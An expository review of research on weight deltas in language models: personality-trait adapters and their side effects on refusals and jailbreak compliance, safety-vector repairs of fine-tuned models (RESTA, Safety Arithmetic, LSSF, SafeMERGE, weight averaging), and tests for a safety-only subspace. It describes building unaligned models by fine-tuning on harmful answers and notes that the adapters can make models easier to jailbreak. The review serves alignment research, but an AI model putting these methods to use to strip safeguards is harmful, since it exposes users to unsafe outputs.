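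A trait delta seems to work even on a model somewhat different from the one it came from. The researchers mixed the weights of Llama's chat version with those of its raw pre-trained version, and the adapters still worked when the chat version made up only a quarter of the mixture. In the second-order expansion, this suggests that the gradient for the trait changes fairly slowly between the chat model and that mixture. The adapters appeared to fail on mixtures closer to the raw model, but these may have been unable to answer a multiple-choice questionnaire even without an adapter.

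The method was less successful with a model trained only on text from before 1930. The trait descriptions had to be rewritten in period language, and only some adapters worked, including the one that suppresses conscientiousness. When asked how to resist returning to a distracting place, the unmodified model recommended finding a better occupation. With the adapter applied at coefficient 1.5, the model gave a long account of its dislike of being disturbed and its preference for comfort. At 2, its entire answer was "by not going back." The answer at 1.5 arguably sounds more selfish and irritable than disorganised, which would mean the adapter also changed agreeableness or neuroticism.

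### What a rank-1 adapter shows

The original adapters had rank 64. When the researchers reduced them to as low as rank 1, the trait change and the model's performance both remained strong. At rank 1, the change to each table of weights is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it detects one pattern in the table's input and adds one pattern to its output, in proportion to how strongly the input pattern is present. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, that takes 8,000 numbers, compared with 512,000 at rank 64.

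The rank-1 result shows that a trait can be compact, and therefore easy to store and scale, but not that each trait has a clean direction of its own. Every delta, whatever its rank, is a single vector in weight space and so has a single direction. Rank describes how simple the change to each table is. A simple change can still carry several traits at once, since later layers may use the added pattern to set the tone of an answer, its length and whether to refuse.

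### Adding traits together

In one test of addition, the researchers applied a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier to Llama together. Its conscientiousness score was close to that with the suppressor alone, and its extraversion score was close to that with the amplifier alone. In another test, they varied the coefficients of the openness and neuroticism amplifiers, including negative values, and the two scores changed roughly independently.

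The abstract of *Persona Cartography* describes the adapters as "approximately additive", but comparing the combined score with the single-adapter score is not quite a test of additivity. If the suppressor alone lowers conscientiousness by 3 points and the extraversion amplifier alone lowers it by 0.5, additivity predicts a combined fall of 3.5 points. A combined fall of 3 would match the suppressor alone exactly but leave a cross-term of +0.5. The two tests agree only when the second adapter has almost no main effect on the first adapter's trait.

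The second test is more informative about cross-terms because it varies both coefficients. If the deltas interacted strongly, the effect of changing the openness coefficient would depend on the neuroticism coefficient, but the researchers saw little such dependence.

In the test with conscientiousness and extraversion, the combined effects on the traits that neither adapter targeted (openness, agreeableness and neuroticism) were harder to predict. These side effects may not matter much to someone designing a pleasant character, but they matter more for safety. A developer who merges a friendliness adapter with a diligence adapter may not have targeted refusal at all, in which case any change in refusal would also be a side effect.

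### How far the model can move

Adding traits also reduces the model's ability once the changes become large. The researchers combined five adapters in Llama, one for each trait, with random coefficients, and measured its MMLU accuracy. Accuracy usually fell little while the coefficients summed to no more than about 2. Above that, a loss became much more likely, though its size varied with the choice of adapters. The coefficients of five adapters at full strength sum to 5, so for this model each trait in a five-trait personality has to be set weaker than it would be alone.

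The sum of the coefficients is convenient, but it doesn't measure how far the weights have moved. The adapters had roughly equal norms, so suppose each has length 1 and they are all at right angles. Five coefficients of 0.4 sum to 2 and move the weights by √(5 × 0.16) ≈ 0.89. One coefficient of 1.6 and four of 0.1 also sum to 2, but move the weights by √(2.56 + 0.04) ≈ 1.61, nearly twice as far. Both distances are larger if the adapters point partly the same way. Some adapters had high cosine similarities, which may help to explain why the combined scale predicted accuracy so loosely.

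Larger models lost much less of their MMLU accuracy when the researchers amplified a trait. This may be because the linear approximation holds over a wider region in larger models, or because a multiple-choice test does not detect the damage, since a model can choose the right letter and still write worse paragraphs. A model's score can also fall when its writing is no worse, if a very talkative personality adds so much commentary that the model no longer gives its answer as a single letter.

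### Personality changes that affect safety

The researchers then tested how the trait adapters affect safety behaviour, which they had not trained directly. They first used CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline. Lowering Llama's agreeableness made it comply with more of them, even though the written definition of agreeableness included trust and compliance. The definition also included altruism and concern for others, and in this case the concern for others may have outweighed the rest.

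WildJailbreak, the second test, contains harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training (jailbreaks) and harmless requests that resemble them. Raising agreeableness reduced compliance with the jailbreaks but made Llama refuse more of the harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness slightly reduced compliance with the jailbreaks and hardly affected compliance with the harmless requests. No single adapter made the model safer against jailbreaks while keeping unnecessary refusals low, but combining the agreeableness and conscientiousness amplifiers did.

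This is the most promising safety result in the paper, but it is harder to explain by addition than it first appears. Suppose that agreeableness raises refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 30%, and that conscientiousness leaves them at 10%. If the effects add, using both adapters at full strength should give 30%, because conscientiousness alone doesn't reduce refusals. A result of 12% would mean a cross-term of −18 percentage points. The merge would then work because the adapters interact, which contradicts additivity.

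The researchers also rescaled the adapters when combining them, so a simpler explanation is that the smaller amount of agreeableness caused fewer unnecessary refusals, without any interaction between the traits. Conscientiousness could then make up for some of the lost protection against jailbreaks. Comparing the merge with agreeableness alone at the same reduced coefficient would distinguish the explanations. If unnecessary refusals are equally low in both, conscientiousness did not reduce them.

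In either case, the experiment supports only the practical claim that searching over two coefficients can find a better compromise than searching over one. It does not identify a safety direction. The useful combination depends on Llama's existing balance between caution and helpfulness, and another model might need a different one. The researchers acknowledge that anyone can use the adapters to make a model easier to jailbreak or more sycophantic, but they consider the added risk small because people can already do this by fine-tuning these openly available models. Deltas trained on safety behaviour itself, which developers can add to a model whose safety has weakened, bear more directly on whether safety behaviour is a direction in the weights.

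### The control adapter that was not neutral

The control adapter was trained in the same way as the others, with a description telling the model not to vary on any of the five traits. Ideally it would have had no effect, but it changed Gemma's frustration on the impossible puzzles. It also changed how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did.

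Comparing the agreeableness amplifier only with the unmodified model could overstate how much agreeableness changes the rate of apologies. If the control changes the rate by 8 percentage points and the amplifier changes it by 10, perhaps only 2 of the amplifier's 10 points come from agreeableness. The other 8 could come from any part of the training that the two adapters share, such as the teacher's manner or the many pages of self-reflection.

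In an idealised version, each trait delta is the sum of a shared part s and a trait part t, and the suppressor's delta is s − t.

| What one adds to the model | Shared part | Trait part |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | s | t |
| Suppressor | s | −t |
| Amplifier with its sign reversed | −s | −t |
| Half of (amplifier minus suppressor) | 0 | t |
| Amplifiers for all five traits | 5s | t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ |

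The reversed amplifier and the suppressor differ by 2s. Since they had similar effects on Gemma's frustration, the shared part must matter less than the trait part on that measure. For unjustified apologies, the control result suggests that the shared part may account for most of the effect. The last row shows another problem with combining adapters. The shared part accumulates because it points in the same direction in each adapter, while the five trait parts point in different directions. A developer who combines five traits could therefore add a large shared part without intending to.

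Taking half the difference between an amplifier and its suppressor would cancel s exactly in this idealised case. Subtracting the control adapter is a less reliable way to remove s, because the control had its own description to follow. A model told not to vary on any trait may become unusually bland or deferential, and subtracting the control would then add the opposite of that manner to every trait.

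Although the traits still rise and fall with the coefficient, the control result weakens the interpretation of the delta as the direction of the trait. The shared part of the delta also scales smoothly, so a smooth dose-response curve on a downstream behaviour cannot show which part is responsible.

### Whether each trait has a direction of its own

Moderate changes to a trait had little effect on tests of general knowledge, maths and truthfulness, so at those coefficients traits can change fairly independently of these abilities. The evidence that traits can be separated from one another is weaker, because every adapter changed its target trait most but also changed others.

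The leakage could come from the training data. If the teacher tends to write conscientious characters as slightly less open, the paired answers will contain both differences, and the adapter will learn both regardless of the written description. Better data could fix that. But the model being trained might already have learned to associate the traits during pre-training, because they are correlated in the people whose writing it was trained on. In that case, cleaner training pairs may not be enough. The experiments do not distinguish between the two causes.

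The researchers also tried starting from the models' own behaviour instead of human psychology. They collected 2,500 conversations between Llama and simulated users, had the model answer a 72-item questionnaire after each, and looked for groups of answers that varied together. They found four, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. The same groups appeared only partly in other models.

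They then trained adapters for initiative. The amplifier raised initiative, while the suppressor had a weaker and less specific effect. Both adapters lowered epistemic caution. A single direction with purely linear effects can't explain this, because reversing it should raise whatever the amplifier lowers. The shared part s could explain the result if the training itself makes the model less cautious. So could the squared term in the second-order expansion, which has the same sign whichever way the weights move. Applying the amplifier with a negative coefficient would distinguish these explanations. Caution should rise if the shared part is responsible and fall if the squared term is.

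One experiment tried to remove the shared part directly. The researchers treated the ten trait adapters for Llama and the unmodified model as eleven points in weight space and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the next, and so on. Eleven points vary in at most ten directions. The tenth, along which they varied least, cleanly separated the unmodified model from all ten adapters, and the researchers asked whether it represented a bias from the training.

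The separation alone is weak evidence of one, because ten unrelated deltas of equal length, all at right angles, would also produce it. The eleven points would vary least along the sum of the ten deltas, where the unmodified model sits at 0 and every delta sits at 1/√10, or about 0.32, of its length. The more telling result is that the adapters lost their traits when the researchers shifted them along this direction in the hope of making them cleaner. The direction was therefore not a layer of bias that could be removed while leaving the personality in place.

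## Adding a safety vector to restore lost safety

Companies often adapt an aligned model by fine-tuning it on their own data, and this can weaken its safety behaviour even when the data are harmless. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its share of unsafe answers to the harmful requests in DirectHarm rose from 5.0% to 27.8%. A common explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites weights that previously learned behaviour depends on.

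How much safety a model loses depends on the model and the task. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors. Its rate of harmful answers on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, rose from 0% to 30.1%. The same data raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

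Developers could train the model on safety data again, but the data used in the original alignment are rarely public. Adding back a weight delta that encodes the lost safety behaviour takes less compute than retraining.

### The repair step by step

The method in Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, is called RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". It treats the delta from fine-tuning as a mixture of the change that the developer wanted and a loss of safety:

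τ_task = τ_ideal − λδ_safe

Adding the safety vector δ_safe with coefficient γ then gives

θ_repaired = θ_aligned + τ_ideal − (λ − γ)δ_safe

The loss cancels when γ equals λ. In practice, the repair goes as follows:

1. Obtain an aligned and an unaligned version of the model. The unaligned version can be the model from before alignment, if its developer has published it. Otherwise, one can make it by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful questions with helpful answers.
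2. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned weights to get the safety vector.
3. Optionally, keep only part of the vector, in the hope of leaving out changes unrelated to safety.
4. Choose a coefficient and add the vector to the fine-tuned model.

The first equation holds for any vector δ and any λ, even if δ came from training on poems, because τ_ideal can be defined as τ_task + λδ. The equation is therefore not evidence that the repair will work. The empirical claim is that the repaired model has both the new skill and the old safety behaviour.

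Alignment also teaches helpfulness, so Bhardwaj and colleagues made their own unaligned version to keep helpfulness out of the safety vector. Their safety vector is therefore a harmful delta, τ_harm, with its sign reversed, and the repaired model is θ_aligned + τ_task − γτ_harm. This is the same operation as subtracting a toxic delta from GPT-2, except that the model also contains a task delta, τ_task.

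### Three methods from 2024

To build the vector for RESTA, Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions. They then added the vector to models fine-tuned on general instructions in three languages, on code and on maths. Averaged over these models and three existing safety benchmarks, the harmfulness score fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned models. They used a coefficient of 0.5 throughout, so these results do not depend on tuning it for each task. The benchmarks contain only harmful questions, so they do not measure how often the models refuse harmless ones.

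They also tested the models on their own benchmark, CatQA, where the score for adapters fell from 33.6% to 12.2%. This is weaker evidence, because they built the vector using 100 CatQA questions, which they picked because one of their fine-tuned models answered them unsafely.

RESTA can also use DARE, which sets a random 30% of the task delta's entries to zero and divides the rest by 0.7. This keeps the average change the same, so to first order the expected loss of safety is also the same. The researchers acknowledge that the rescaling may cancel any benefit.

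In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) subtracted the largest 10% of entries, by magnitude, in a harmful delta from a model's weights, then pushed its activations towards those that accompany safe answers. On WizardMath, a fine-tuned maths model, subtraction alone reduced the rate of unsafe answers on AdvBench from 79.6% to 51.4%. The activation change alone had no effect, but the two together reduced the rate to 37.7%, a fall of 41.9 percentage points, which is well above the sum of the separate effects.

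Their experiment on the standard Llama-2 chat model suggests that a harmful delta encodes more than harmful behaviour. Subtracting the whole delta slightly increased the share of unsafe answers, from 19.8% to 21.7%, while subtracting only its largest entries reduced it to 12.9%.

Hazra and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests using XSTest. The rate fell from 17.8% to 8.7% for the Llama-2 chat model and rose from 5.2% to 5.7% for Mistral. The method therefore did more than make the models refuse everything, although these figures cover both steps together and don't isolate the weight change. The researchers didn't search systematically for the best settings, but they chose the 10% cutoff after comparing its effects on unsafe answers and on MMLU. They also trained the harmful delta on every question in NicheHazardQA, one of their five safety tests.

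Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, edits the fine-tuning delta instead of adding a safety vector to it. As Djuhera and colleagues describe it, the method compares each layer of an adapter with the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights in that layer. If the adapter's change points too far from the main directions of that difference, Safe LoRA projects it back towards them. The method needs a model from before alignment but no training on harmful data.

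### LSSF: keeping a low-rank part of the vector

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, argue that a safety vector also contains changes that damage other abilities. Their method, low-rank safety subspace fusion, tries to filter these out one table of weights at a time:

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on 500 harmful queries with harmful answers, and subtract the result from the aligned model to get δ_safe.
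2. Give the aligned model 128 other harmful queries and collect its refusals. For each table W, record the inputs X that reach it as the model processes these queries and refusals, and compute the outputs Z = WX.
3. Standardise Z and apply singular value decomposition, which writes it as USVᵀ. The columns of U are directions in the table's output, and the singular values σᵢ in S measure how strongly the outputs vary along each one.
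4. Keep the r strongest directions, U_r, and project the safety vector onto them: U_rU_rᵀδ_safe.
5. Give the strongest directions extra weight and add the result to the fine-tuned model.

The number of directions, r, differs between tables. Let pᵢ be σᵢ² divided by the sum of the squared singular values. Zhou and colleagues add up −pᵢ log pᵢ, starting with the strongest direction, until the running total exceeds a chosen share η of the full total. For example, if three directions have p values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the running totals are 31%, 71% and 100% of the full total. Setting η to 0.7 keeps two directions, and setting it to 0.9 keeps all three, even though the first two account for 90% of the sum of the squared singular values. This rule therefore keeps more weak directions than a cutoff based on p alone.

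Step 5 applies the extra weight to both copies of U_r, so a weight of 1.5 on the strongest direction multiplies that part of the safety vector by 2.25.

This procedure finds directions that are active when the model refuses harmful queries, but it does not check whether they are also active when the model does something else, so a direction that matters for writing any English sentence could rank highly. Zhou and colleagues prove that the selected directions exclude the damaging part of the vector, but they assume that changes irrelevant to safety do not appear among the strongest directions, which is close to what they need to prove.

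They tested LSSF on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two of the tasks were to classify news articles (AG's News) and questions (Yahoo Answers) by topic, using adapters. The third was to answer medical questions in Chinese, using full fine-tuning. They seem to have mixed harmful examples into the training data, which would explain why the models lost so much safety. A separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the answers to three sets of harmful questions. Each cell shows the score before and after the repair:

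| Task and model | Task score | AdvBench refusals | HarmfulQA refusals | CatQA refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, Qwen | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.09 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.19 → 0.93 |
| News, Llama | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.04 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 1.00 | 0.12 → 1.00 |
| Yahoo, Qwen | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.99 | 0.12 → 0.99 |
| Yahoo, Llama | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.04 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.99 | 0.12 → 0.99 |
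| Medical, Qwen | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.21 → 0.99 | 0.54 → 0.94 | 0.15 → 0.95 |
| Medical, Llama | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.11 → 0.99 | 0.49 → 0.99 | 0.12 → 0.99 |

The task score is accuracy for the two classification tasks and BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference answers, for the medical task. The repair brought the refusal rate close to 100% with little loss in task score. Results were similar for versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 14 billion weights.

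Llama-Guard only labels an answer safe or unsafe, so these refusal rates could include meaningless answers. The task scores show that the models could still perform their tasks, so widespread damage to the models is unlikely.

Over-refusal is a more serious concern, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure it. In a separate experiment, they report that the original Llama refused 87% of AdvBench, while the repaired Llama models refused 99% or 100%. The repair seems to have made Llama more cautious than it was before fine-tuning, so it may also refuse more harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues also studied how η and the extra weight affected refusals and task scores, but they describe no separate set of harmful questions for choosing these settings.

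LSSF performed much better than RESTA in the LSSF paper's comparison. On the Llama-based Yahoo model, RESTA left accuracy at 0.25 and AdvBench refusals at 0.33. But the comparison used a RESTA coefficient of 1, twice the value that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, and the low scores on both measures suggest that the change was too large. Projecting a vector cannot lengthen it, so some of LSSF's advantage may come from the vector's length rather than its direction, although LSSF's extra weighting lengthens the vector again.

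A second experiment gives better evidence that the filter removes something harmful. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama on examples about jailbreaks to make it safer. AdvBench refusals rose from 0.87 to 0.98, but scores fell from 68.3 to 20.0 on BBH, a reasoning test, and from 81.7 to 35.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. They then added to the original model only the part of this change that the filter kept. Refusals stayed at 0.98, and the BBH and IFEval scores recovered to 68.5 and 81.9.

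Much of the original change was therefore unnecessary for the gain in refusals. Showing that the choice of directions matters, and not just the vector's smaller size, would also require testing the whole vector shrunk to the length of the filtered one. If that preserved both the refusals and the abilities, the filter would add little. The researchers compared LSSF with DARE, which preserved the gain in refusals but left BBH at 20.0. That comparison doesn't show whether shrinking the vector would be enough, because DARE keeps the average change at its original size.

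### Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning

Farn and colleagues restored safety without a safety vector. They averaged the aligned model and the fine-tuned model, giving the fine-tuned model a share λ:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_fine-tuned = θ_aligned + λτ_task

Averaging this way is the same as applying the task delta at a smaller coefficient, as the second form shows. It needs no harmful data or third model. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each cell lists the values for the original, fine-tuned and averaged models.

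| Task | Task score | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3%, 67.8%, 69.2% | 0%, 4.3%, 0.6% | 1.2%, 12.4%, 6.4% |
| Medical conversations | 0.524, 0.571, 0.574 | 0%, 30.1%, 0.3% | 1.2%, 38.9%, 4.1% |
| Code | 71.6%, 74.2%, 75.3% | 0%, 2.3%, 0.7% | 1.2%, 11.7%, 4.3% |
| Using software tools | 0.898, 0.899, 0.927 | 0%, 0.8%, 0.8% | 1.2%, 3.5%, 2.4% |

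The averaged model did at least as well as the fine-tuned one on every task, and it was usually much safer. The results were less consistent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After it was fine-tuned to use software tools, averaging raised its rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 8.1% to 9.4%.

Averaging works this well only because safety does not decline in proportion to the coefficient. For medical conversations, if harmful answers rose in a straight line from 0% at λ = 0 to 30.1% at λ = 1, the rate would be 3.0% at λ = 0.1, the smallest value that Farn and colleagues tried. The averaged model's rate was only 0.3%, so most of the harm must appear as λ approaches 1. The averaged model had already gained as much skill as the fine-tuned one, so the task score must rise early. A model at an intermediate λ can therefore keep most of the skill and avoid most of the harm.

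The researchers chose λ by performance on held-out task data, without using the safety tests. This makes their safety results more convincing than if they had picked the safest value. They did not measure refusals of harmless requests, but averaging carries less risk of over-refusal than adding a safety vector, because it moves the model back towards a known starting point without going past it. If safety changes steadily along that path, averaging can't make the model safer than it was originally.

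### SafeMERGE: repairing selected layers

SafeMERGE draws on both averaging and safety vectors, but changes only some layers. Djuhera and colleagues made a "safe" adapter by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful requests paired with safe responses. In layers where the task adapter seemed to have damaged safety, they replaced it with a weighted average of the two adapters. The task adapter's share was usually 70% or 80%. The method changed 28 of the 64 adapter layers in Llama-2 and 34 of the 56 in the Qwen models.

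The layers were selected using the test from Safe LoRA. Let V be the aligned weights minus the unaligned weights in one layer, and Δ the task adapter's change to that layer. The test computes the cosine similarity between Δ and VVᵀΔ, and marks the layer as unsafe if the value is below a threshold of about 0.7. Multiplying by VVᵀ emphasises the directions that alignment changed most, so a high value means the adapter mainly changed those directions too.

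Djuhera and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a layer's change is at right angles to the safety direction or opposed to it. The formula doesn't support the second reading, because reversing the sign of Δ also reverses the sign of VVᵀΔ and leaves the cosine unchanged. An adapter that exactly undid the alignment change (Δ = −V) would get the same score as one that repeated it (Δ = V). The test can detect that an adapter changed different directions from those that alignment changed, but not whether the adapter made the model less safe.

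The method nevertheless worked well in their experiments. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on school maths, they report these scores:

| Model or repair | Maths accuracy | Unsafe answers, DirectHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuned model | 78.2% | 28.3% |
| RESTA | 74.2% | 11.9% |
| Full merge with the aligned model | 77.1% | 13.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9% | 15.1% |
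| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% |

RESTA left both scores close to those of the original model, as if it had mostly undone the fine-tuning. Djuhera and colleagues also adapted a full merge with the aligned model from the work on averaging, and it removed 14.8 of the 17.0 percentage points of added harm. SafeMERGE also shrinks the task adapter in every layer it changes, so some of its benefit may come from the shrinking rather than the safe adapter. Shrinking the task adapter in the same layers without adding the safe adapter would show how much.

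These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the safe adapter with the lowest rate of unsafe answers on DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, the same tests they used to evaluate the repair. They also varied the threshold and the adapters' shares while measuring DirectHarm and maths accuracy. Tuning on a separate set of harmful requests would have avoided this bias. Their main tests do not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

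### Why a successful repair doesn't isolate safety

One possible control is to add a random delta with the same norm as the safety vector. If that also reduced harmful answers, the repair might work by disturbing what fine-tuning had learned rather than by restoring a safety direction. With billions of dimensions, a random delta is almost certainly nearly orthogonal to the gradient for refusal, so it should have little first-order effect. A delta from unrelated training, such as training on poems, would be a harder test, because training changes the directions that matter to the model's output. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Farn and colleagues ran either control. Hazra and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues compared their main results with other repairs, but those comparisons don't show whether an unrelated delta would have helped.

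A safety vector that beat both controls could still change other traits. Suppose a model has three weights and its tendency to refuse harmful requests depends only on the first. Adding either (0.5, 0, 0) or (0.5, 0.9, −0.4) restores the same amount of refusal, but the second delta also changes the other two weights, which might control how warmly the model writes and how willing it is to discuss medicine. The two deltas would score the same on a test of harmful requests and school maths.

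The same is true of a real model to first order. The change in refusal on a prompt is gᵀδ, so adding any vector at right angles to g to δ does not affect the repair. In a model with 7 billion weights, two equally successful safety vectors could therefore differ in almost 7 billion dimensions. A repair shows that a particular delta is enough to change safety behaviour, but many others may be too. Reversing a harmful delta, adding a safe adapter and shrinking the task delta all reduced harmful answers, although they change the weights in different ways. Whether any of these changes is specific to safety depends on what other behaviour it affects.

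## Testing for a subspace that holds only safety

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a subspace specific to safety in four experiments on five open Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. They concluded that safety is entangled with general learning and has no linear subspace of its own. If they are right, methods such as Safe LoRA, which filter weight changes through a supposed safety subspace, will make a model less skilled whenever they make it safer.

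### How to build a candidate subspace

The researchers started from one of two safety vectors: the aligned weights minus the base weights, or the weights of a safety-tuned model minus the base weights. They then split the delta for each table of weights using singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of rank-1 changes:

V = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Like a rank-1 adapter, each term detects one input pattern v and adds one output pattern u, with strength σ. The output patterns are at right angles to one another, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The first k output patterns span the candidate subspace, because alignment changed the table most along them.

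Let U_k be the matrix with these k patterns as its columns. Multiplying a later delta τ by P = U_kU_kᵀ keeps only the part of τ in the subspace they span, and multiplying it by I − P keeps the rest. The energy-kept ratio, ‖Pτ‖²/‖τ‖², is the share of the delta's squared norm that lies in the subspace.

Suppose a weight matrix has two outputs, and alignment changed the first output much more than the second. With k = 1, the candidate subspace is the first output. If a later delta has a first row of (0.6, 0) and a second row of (0, 0.8), its squared norm is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. P keeps the first row, which holds 36% of the squared norm, and I − P keeps the second row, which holds the other 64%.

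These subspaces are large. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a quarter of the output patterns is 1,024, and each can respond to any input, so the subspace has about 4.2 million dimensions. It also contains the reverse of every change in it, so a delta that undoes alignment can lie inside it as easily as one that strengthens alignment.

### Maths and harm inside the subspace

The researchers fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset. They projected each resulting delta onto the candidate subspace and added only the projected part to the model. They then measured accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, and had GPT-4o-mini score answers to AdvBench from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

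A subspace specific to safety should contain most of the harmful delta's effect and little of the maths delta's. For comparison, the experiment also included projections onto randomly chosen output patterns from the same alignment delta, and onto patterns from a random matrix. All three kinds of subspace kept about the same energy when they had the same number of patterns, so a difference in behaviour can't come from a difference in norm.

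Take Llama-2 7B. Harmful training raised its harm score from 1.74 to 3.41, a rise of 1.67. The quarter of the patterns that alignment changed most produced a rise of 0.60, while a random quarter produced only 0.17. Maths training raised accuracy from 20% to 30%. The dominant quarter gave 4 of those 10 points and the random quarter gave 3. The table shows the same calculation for all five models:

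| Model | Rise in harm: full delta | Dominant quarter | Random quarter | Rise in maths: full delta | Dominant quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.27 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 23 points | 8 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 14 points | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 11 points | 3 | 2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 10 points | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 7 points | 0 | 1 |

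Ponkshe and colleagues interpret this as a symmetry, in which the dominant directions make any training more effective, whether it teaches maths or harm. The results for the two smallest models fit that description well. In the three larger models, the dominant quarter of the patterns clearly carried more harm than a random quarter, but its advantage in maths was at most one point, or about 13 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance. The dominant half did better at maths than a random half in all five models, though only by one or two points. The dominant directions therefore aren't specific to safety, but the results for the larger models don't show that these directions amplify maths and harm equally.

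The table covers only the aligned models. Safety tuning lowered the Llama-2 base model's harm score from 4.27 to just 3.54, whereas the official aligned version scores 1.74. Because the weight delta from this tuning made the base model only slightly safer, the aligned models provide a better test for a safety subspace.

The researchers also checked that the projections weren't breaking the models or making them refuse everything. In two Qwen models, MMLU accuracy hardly changed, and the models refused only about 3% to 6% of harmless requests in XSTest. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model did not separate safety from learning either. The results also did not change for a Llama model that the researchers had aligned using direct preference optimisation.

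### Removing the subspace from a contaminated delta

A developer is more likely to face training data that are mostly useful but include some harmful examples. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore trained on a mix of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then used I − P to remove the part of the delta inside the candidate subspace. If harm were concentrated there, the harm score would fall faster than maths accuracy.

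They report that harm and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the dominant directions reduced harm at a similar rate to removing random ones, but it reduced maths accuracy more. The candidate subspace was therefore a slightly worse filter for harm than a random subspace.

The paper plots these removals as curves. Its table for the same training data seems to cover the opposite operation, keeping only the part inside the subspace. The caption describes it that way, and the scores rise with the number of directions. These scores are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. In Llama-3.2 1B, the dominant half of the directions raised maths accuracy by 12 points and the harm score by 0.25, compared with 9 points and 0.23 for a random half. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the dominant half raised maths accuracy by only 1 point but the harm score by 0.30, compared with 2 points and 0.16 for a random half.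 Harm was somewhat more concentrated in the dominant directions than maths was in Qwen, and less so in Llama, but neither model came close to the clean separation that a filter would need.

### Comparing the directions of different deltas

Safety might still have a subspace outside the dominant directions of the alignment delta. The researchers looked for one by comparing the directions of the maths, harmful and alignment deltas. They reasoned that alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so both should change the weights within the safety subspace, if one exists, while maths training should mostly change them outside it.

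For each delta, they took the fewest output patterns that account for a chosen share of its squared norm. If Q_a and Q_b are the matrices of patterns for two deltas, with k_a and k_b columns, their mode subspace overlap is

overlap = ‖Q_aᵀQ_b‖² / min(k_a, k_b)

The score is 0 when the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected score of max(k_a, k_b)/d, so two sets of 400 patterns among 4,096 dimensions should score about 0.10 by chance.

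All three pairs of deltas overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful deltas were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. In the aligned models, the maths and harmful deltas generally overlapped most. When the researchers replaced the alignment delta with the safety-tuning delta, the safety-tuning delta overlapped much more with the maths delta than with the harmful one.

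How the deltas were made may explain part of this. The maths and harmful deltas both start from the aligned model and use the same training settings, while a company produced the alignment delta from a different starting point with its own methods. That could make the maths and harmful deltas similar for reasons unrelated to safety. It does not explain why safety tuning overlaps more with maths than with harm, but the amount of training might, since the maths set is five times as large as the harmful one.

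A small safety subspace could also go unnoticed. Suppose the alignment and harmful deltas each have 400 important patterns, of which five carry safety and match perfectly, while the other 395 match only by chance. The overlap would rise from 0.098 to about 0.108, and a shared style of answering could easily produce a larger difference. The comparison is therefore evidence against a safety subspace that dominates both deltas, but very little evidence against one with a few directions.

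The researchers applied the same score to activations. They gave the models 5,000 prompts from each of three sets, one maths and two harmful, and recorded the internal state at the last generated token. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths set, which suggests that harmful prompts have no large region of their own. A single activation direction could still separate harmful prompts from maths prompts if it accounted for little of the total variation. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that changing particular activation directions can control refusals in a given model, but they dispute the stronger claim that these directions form a stable subspace that holds only safety.

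### Why a specific direction could still exist

All the weight experiments use directions selected by how much training changed the weights along them. The size of that change is a poor guide to what a direction does, because alignment training may make its largest changes to the format and tone of answers and only a small change to what the model refuses.

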